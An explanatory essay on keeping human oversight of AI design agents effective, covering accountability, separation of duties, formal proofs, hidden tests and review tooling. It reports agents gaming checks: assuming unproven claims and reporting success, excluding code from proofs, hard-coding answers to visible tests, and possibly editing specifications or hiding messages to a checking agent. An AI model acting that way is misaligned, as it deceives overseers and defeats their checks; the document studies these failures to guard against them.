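In the kettle case, someone left the old file in the folder, the agent used it, the laboratory copied the load and the engineer signed. A manager had decided how many documents one person should approve in an afternoon. Each of these people can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and agents make it worse because they take over some of the steps but cannot be held responsible for them.

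Liability without fault is a good answer to the problem of compensation. The manufacturer owes the customer money no matter who was to blame, so the court does not have to divide the blame first. The answer is weaker when the victim is a business, or when the manufacturer is bankrupt and nobody else is liable.

It also does not ensure that anyone learns from the accident. The kettle maker's insurer might pay the customer without anyone discovering the old file, which could then mislead the agent again on the next model. Göpfert and colleagues want regulation to keep accountability traceable and provable, and they suggest labelling AI-designed products. A label would do little for the burned customer, whose claim does not depend on who designed the kettle. But a record of the files the agent opened would help prevent the next accident.

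Companies may also be tempted to let the person closest to the accident take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

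That driver could at least have looked at the road, but an engineer who cannot understand a design, or has less than a minute to study it, has no comparable way to prevent an accident. Göpfert and colleagues want people to be accountable because people who aren't will neglect their supervision. But they also require that the people responsible can understand a design well enough to judge its safety. A company that demands a signature from someone who can't do this gets someone to blame but little protection against a bad design.

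When engineers are too overworked to check what they sign, the blame for a faulty design should move to whoever set the workload and had the power to change it. If the blame disappeared instead, signatures would be worthless and companies would benefit from overworking their engineers. The kettle engineer is still partly to blame, because they approved a calculation they had barely read and could have refused to sign. But the manager who scheduled several hundred approvals for one afternoon deserves more of the blame for the burn, because that schedule made a careful check impossible.

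## How can human oversight be kept effective, and what does it cost in speed?

An engineer given several hundred approvals in one afternoon can't review them all meaningfully, even if told to be careful. The company has to change what the agent may do, what the engineer checks, or when the engineer checks it. Göpfert and colleagues propose eight principles for organising such work.

| Principle | What it requires | Reason |
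|---|---|---|
| Human control | People control the overall design process | Otherwise it is out of human control |
| Human accountability | People supervise the work and answer for it | Without accountability, they may neglect supervision, for instance to save money |
| Explainable design | The people responsible understand the product well enough to judge its safety | They cannot supervise what they do not understand |
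| Tested design | Thorough tests back up that understanding | Theoretical understanding is fallible and rarely complete |
| Constrained design | People define the task and its limits narrowly, and check that the design respects them | This leaves less room for errors and manipulation |
| Sandboxed systems | The company separates the design stages and restricts what passes between them | An agent with too much freedom can do harm outside its task |
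| Alignment | The system follows people's intentions and values, and asks when in doubt | Even people who are close sometimes misunderstand each other |
| Holistic design | Engineers judge the product in its wider context | Written constraints tend to be incomplete |

Explainable design means explaining how the product works rather than how the agent designed it. An engineer who understands how a handle joint carries its load can rely on that understanding, even if nobody knows how the language model came up with the joint. For the same reason, Göpfert and colleagues want engineers to be suspicious of features that do not help the product do its job, since they might have a harmful second purpose.

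An agent can make an unacceptable design acceptable by improving it, or by changing the requirements or the test. If it could edit the kettle's specification, for example, it might reduce the 10,000 lifts to 1,000. Göpfert and colleagues therefore want companies to separate setting the task, doing it and checking the result, so that the system that generates a design has no authority to check its own work or alter its task. They also want to stop a designing agent from passing hidden messages to a checking agent, for example in a component's name or an engraving on a CAD model.

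Taken literally, this rule would stop an agent from learning why the last joint it designed broke. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that design needs some flow of information between stages. A sensible reading is that an agent may test its designs as it works, but its own test results do not count as approval.

A rain jacket example from Göpfert and colleagues shows why constraints are not enough. If the only requirement is to keep water out, a coating of toxic "forever chemicals" may be the best solution. The company can ban those chemicals only if someone thinks of them, and the next-best coating may be harmful in another way. Today's language models might avoid forever chemicals without being told, because their training data includes plenty about them. But a company cannot count on an agent to notice every harm that the specification leaves out, so Göpfert and colleagues make engineers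 responsible for considering the wider context.

The principles are plausible, but Göpfert and colleagues relied on their own judgement, not tests, to decide which principle reduces which risk. They advise readers to treat the result with caution. More recent work has tested several ways of putting the principles into practice, mostly in software.

### Computer-checked proof

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. The specification has to be a mathematical statement, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. People then do not need to read the proof, so this method is attractive when agents write more than anyone can review.

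In the most impressive example so far, two MIT researchers used agents to help verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). A kernel is the core of an operating system, which shares out memory and processor time among programs. This one has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of code. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

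One of their theorems is that when a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer can display only those words or one of a few listed errors. This holds even if several processor cores run at once or the power is cut. But the theorem does not guarantee any output, so a computer that stayed silent forever would satisfy it. It also does not rule out one program spying on another's data. The theorem depends on a mathematical model of the processor, and the researchers found a bug in that model too.

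The work still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that requires agents to write both the code and the proofs for whole software projects, found in August that agents still fell short.

Proof nevertheless now takes much less of people's time. For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write and verify encryption and communication software. The agents proved 49,280 separate claims about the code. Philipp estimates that this took people between a fortieth and a twentieth of the time that verification by hand would have taken. The estimate comes from a single comparison, in which supervising the agents on one encryption method took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six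 weeks for something similar. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it would not fail in certain ways while running, not that it computed the right result.

The proofs did not catch some errors. In one program, the agent swapped two values in the formula for an encryption key. Nobody had specified their order, so every proof succeeded, and the program even appeared to connect to another computer. The mistake became apparent only when the first encrypted message arrived garbled at a program written by other people. The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some claims it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof instead.

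In a later paper, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Philipp put something close to the Jülich rule into practice. People review each specification, and software then blocks the agents from editing it. Separate agents repeat every check from a clean start, and each result comes with a list of what people still have to trust. Philipp then tested the system by attacking it. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process failed in six places, which Philipp then fixed. A perfect lock would prevent tampering, but people could still approve and lock a specification that is wrong.

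A proof could show that a kettle's control program always cuts the power when the sensor reports more than 110 °C, but not that the sensor is accurate or that the handle will hold. A proof about the handle would apply only to a mathematical model of the steel, so someone would still have to test the handle by lifting a real kettle.

### Tests the agent never sees

Companies that cannot prove a design correct can keep some of their tests secret from the agent. Architect Labs did this with 15 of the 25 programs it used to evaluate its Frostbite processor.

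*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference hidden tests make. Agents received 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. They could see tests that each checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, and added no new requirements. If the product were a kettle, the visible tests might check the handle and the heating separately, and a hidden test might lift the kettle while it boils.

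The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap was at most 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Giving agents more time to improve their work did not reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests in place of a working compiler.

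Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, since an agent that tries and fails to make the parts work together produces the same gap as one that memorises the answers. The difference hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release the product, because the visible tests are misleading in either case.

Each time the company tells an agent which secret test it failed, the agent can design for that test, so the company needs new ones. The tests also have to be independent of the agent's assumptions. In the earlier case of the wrong load, a secret lifting test would still have missed the weak joint if the laboratory had taken the load from the agent's file instead of weighing a full kettle. Like any tests, secret tests cover only situations that the testers thought of.

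### Sign-off graded by risk

People can check important work more carefully if they don't have to check everything. At Meta, the average code change roughly doubled in length within a year and the number of changes per developer rose by half, so there was about three times as much code per developer to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review.

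One model estimates how likely each code change is to cause an incident. Changes from AI tools with a good record are eligible to skip human review if their estimated risk is in the lowest half. The threshold is the lowest fifth for other AI tools and, by default, the lowest 5% for changes that people wrote. A language model then reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. A person must always review some code, such as code that falls under American financial reporting law. Approved AI changes take effect after a delay, during which someone can still reject them.

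RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. RADAR handles changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these rates don't show that it reviews better than people do. A more informative result is that Meta saw no rise in problems after raising one limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, although other things changed at the same time. The median time in review was 35% shorter than with human reviewers.

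This approach works only if the company can tell which work is risky. Converting a load file at GKN Aerospace looked like clerical work, but an error could have weakened a jet engine. A kettle maker should therefore grade a task by what would happen if it went wrong, not by how difficult it looks. It should also be stricter than Meta, because Meta can reverse a bad change to a website within minutes, while the kettle maker could not fix 100,000 kettles that quickly.

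Engineers also learn about each other's work by reviewing it. Adams and colleagues think that Meta loses little of this learning at present, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones that people usually review. They warn that the loss may grow as RADAR handles more changes.

### Deliberate pacing

Human review can also come too late. Suppose an agent decides to give the kettle a double wall, then designs the handle, lid and packaging around it. An engineer who objects at the end has to throw away most of the work, and may approve a mediocre design to avoid that. But at the start, the engineer may not know enough about weight and cost to decide.

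In November 2026, Reichel and colleagues proposed deliberate pacing, which means choosing when an agent runs freely and when it waits for a person. They distinguish speed, the amount of work done per unit of time, from pace, how that speed varies. The kettle maker could stop the agent once it has worked out two or three concepts, and let it run uninterrupted through thousands of simulated lifts. A pause is worthwhile if the chance it gives people to understand and change an important decision is worth more than the time and attention it takes.

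Nobody has yet tested this proposal in a trial. Reichel and colleagues based it on 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature. Most of the sources assumed that developers write the code themselves and can reflect while doing so. When agents write the code, companies have to set aside separate time for reflection.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) suggests that pausing an agent for human review helps only if people use the pause well. The researchers interviewed ten software practitioners who review agents' plans before the agents start work. Six skimmed or rushed these reviews, and one said they had learned from constant confirmation requests to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions separately and lets developers comment on each one. In a trial with 16 developers,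 people who used it commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and less on how the plan was presented. They felt more in control but took longer than with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the available checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 of those cases produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. They were confident in their work in about four-fifths of the cases where they failed to fix the fault.

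Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of the difference may be time spent repairing the code, so it does not show that five more minutes would have been enough to find the fault. How participants used the time also mattered. For example, a billing program's mistake with refunds showed up if they tried a charge followed by an equal refund or read the code closely, but might not if they only repeated the example they had been given.

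An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. Some of that improvement may be practice, but the result supports the advice from Mitchell and colleagues to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

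Experienced users seem to want agents to pause at particular moments. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### What review costs

Suppose a share h of a project's original working time needs a person, and agents do the rest s times faster. If people and agents take turns, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

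1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

This is Amdahl's law again, with human work as the part that does not speed up.

| Share of work that needs a person | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| None | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

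A kettle project that used to take 50 weeks would take 14 if people kept a fifth of the work and agents did the rest ten times as fast. The human work would take ten of those weeks. If people kept a tenth of the work, the project would take nine and a half weeks, and if they kept none, it would take five.

As agents get faster, keeping some of the work for people slows a project by a larger factor. If people do a fifth of the work, the project takes 2.8 times as long as it would with agents alone when agents are ten times as fast as people, and about 21 times as long when they are 100 times as fast. The temptation to drop human review will therefore grow even if review takes no longer than before.

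The formula overstates the delay from review, because people can often check one part while an agent designs another. Review can also save time later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping five weeks of review raises the chance that the kettle fails its final tests from 10% to 40%, and that a failure delays the product by 20 weeks. The company then saves five weeks but loses six on average.

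Better tools for reviewers can make a project both faster and safer. If a tool halves the time each check takes, the kettle engineers could spend seven weeks on review instead of ten and still do 40% more checking. The project would take 11 weeks instead of 14. Proving a program correct can save even more time, because people review a specification instead of the whole program.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind at Meta. One part uses the developer's conversation with the agent to infer what the developer wanted. Another describes what the code does, without seeing that conversation. The tool compares the two and reports how far the agent has drifted from the request. It also points out the few passages that most need a person's attention. Showing developers the drift score reduced the mismatch by a further 5.76 points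 in a non-randomized rollout. Meta has not attributed any defects to changes that developers reviewed themselves with the tool, but this is weak evidence without an estimate of how many defects to expect.

Tools do not always save time, as the longer reviews with Waypoint show. They work best when they present a design in a form that makes faults easy to see. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests showing a web page as a picture and a data-processing program as a summary of its main steps. Similarly, a kettle engineer might want one drawing of the forces on the handle instead of 300 pages of results.

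### Can companies keep such limits under competition?

If a careful kettle maker takes 14 weeks and its rival takes five, the rival can copy a popular feature and have it in shops before the careful company has finished checking its own version. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a medium-sized company whose management ordered staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review doubled too, and AI largely replaced people as reviewers. Some of the sources Reichel and colleagues reviewed argue that a company in a fast-moving market may have to release something good enough now and improve it later.

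However, a company that releases dangerous kettles may have to recall them and compensate customers, which can hurt it far more than a nine-week delay. Meta still had people review riskier code changes despite a growing backlog of unreviewed code. Speed in design also matters less when other steps are slow. If manufacturing and safety certification take a year, nine extra weeks of checking make the total time about 16% longer than that of a rival that designs its kettle in five weeks.

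Competition is therefore most dangerous where failures appear late or harm people who cannot make the company pay. A company has little reason to keep a slow check that mainly benefits others. A rule that binds every competitor can help. In aviation, for example, no European designer of aircraft parts gains an advantage by skipping the second engineer's check. Göpfert and colleagues cite an economic model in which society does best by adopting a risky new technology slowly at first and then faster. Companies may still prefer to move quickly because they do not bear all of the risk.

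### Transparent tools or autonomous designers?

Göpfert and colleagues want developers to build transparent tools that help engineers and leave them in control, instead of pursuing a "grand vision" of autonomous research and development. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also prefer tools that amplify engineers' abilities, partly because they worry that supervising autonomous agents will exhaust people.

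Supporters of autonomy can reply that people are slow and often poor checkers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people let most hidden faults through even though they were in charge. Transparency can also weaken oversight. Felder and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right, and reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. People also don't need to understand how an agent found a proof if a reliable checker accepts it.

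Mitchell and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated the more ambitious claim that AI systems will eventually follow people's intentions so well that oversight becomes unnecessary. They add that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could instead produce agents that are good at appearing to do what people want. Automatic checks that do not depend on approval would avoid this problem, but people would still have to decide what to check.

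The better choice depends mainly on whether there is a good check that does not rely on the agent or on a person's attention. In the xv6 project, agents wrote a proof that no one needed to read, but two experts decided what it should prove. A kettle maker could give an agent similar freedom with the program that switches off the heating, because people can specify exactly what it must do. An engineer needs to judge the shape of the handle and spout, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen when someone pours boiling water. That judgment requires experience designing handles, so the company may want to keep some design work for people even after agents become better at it.
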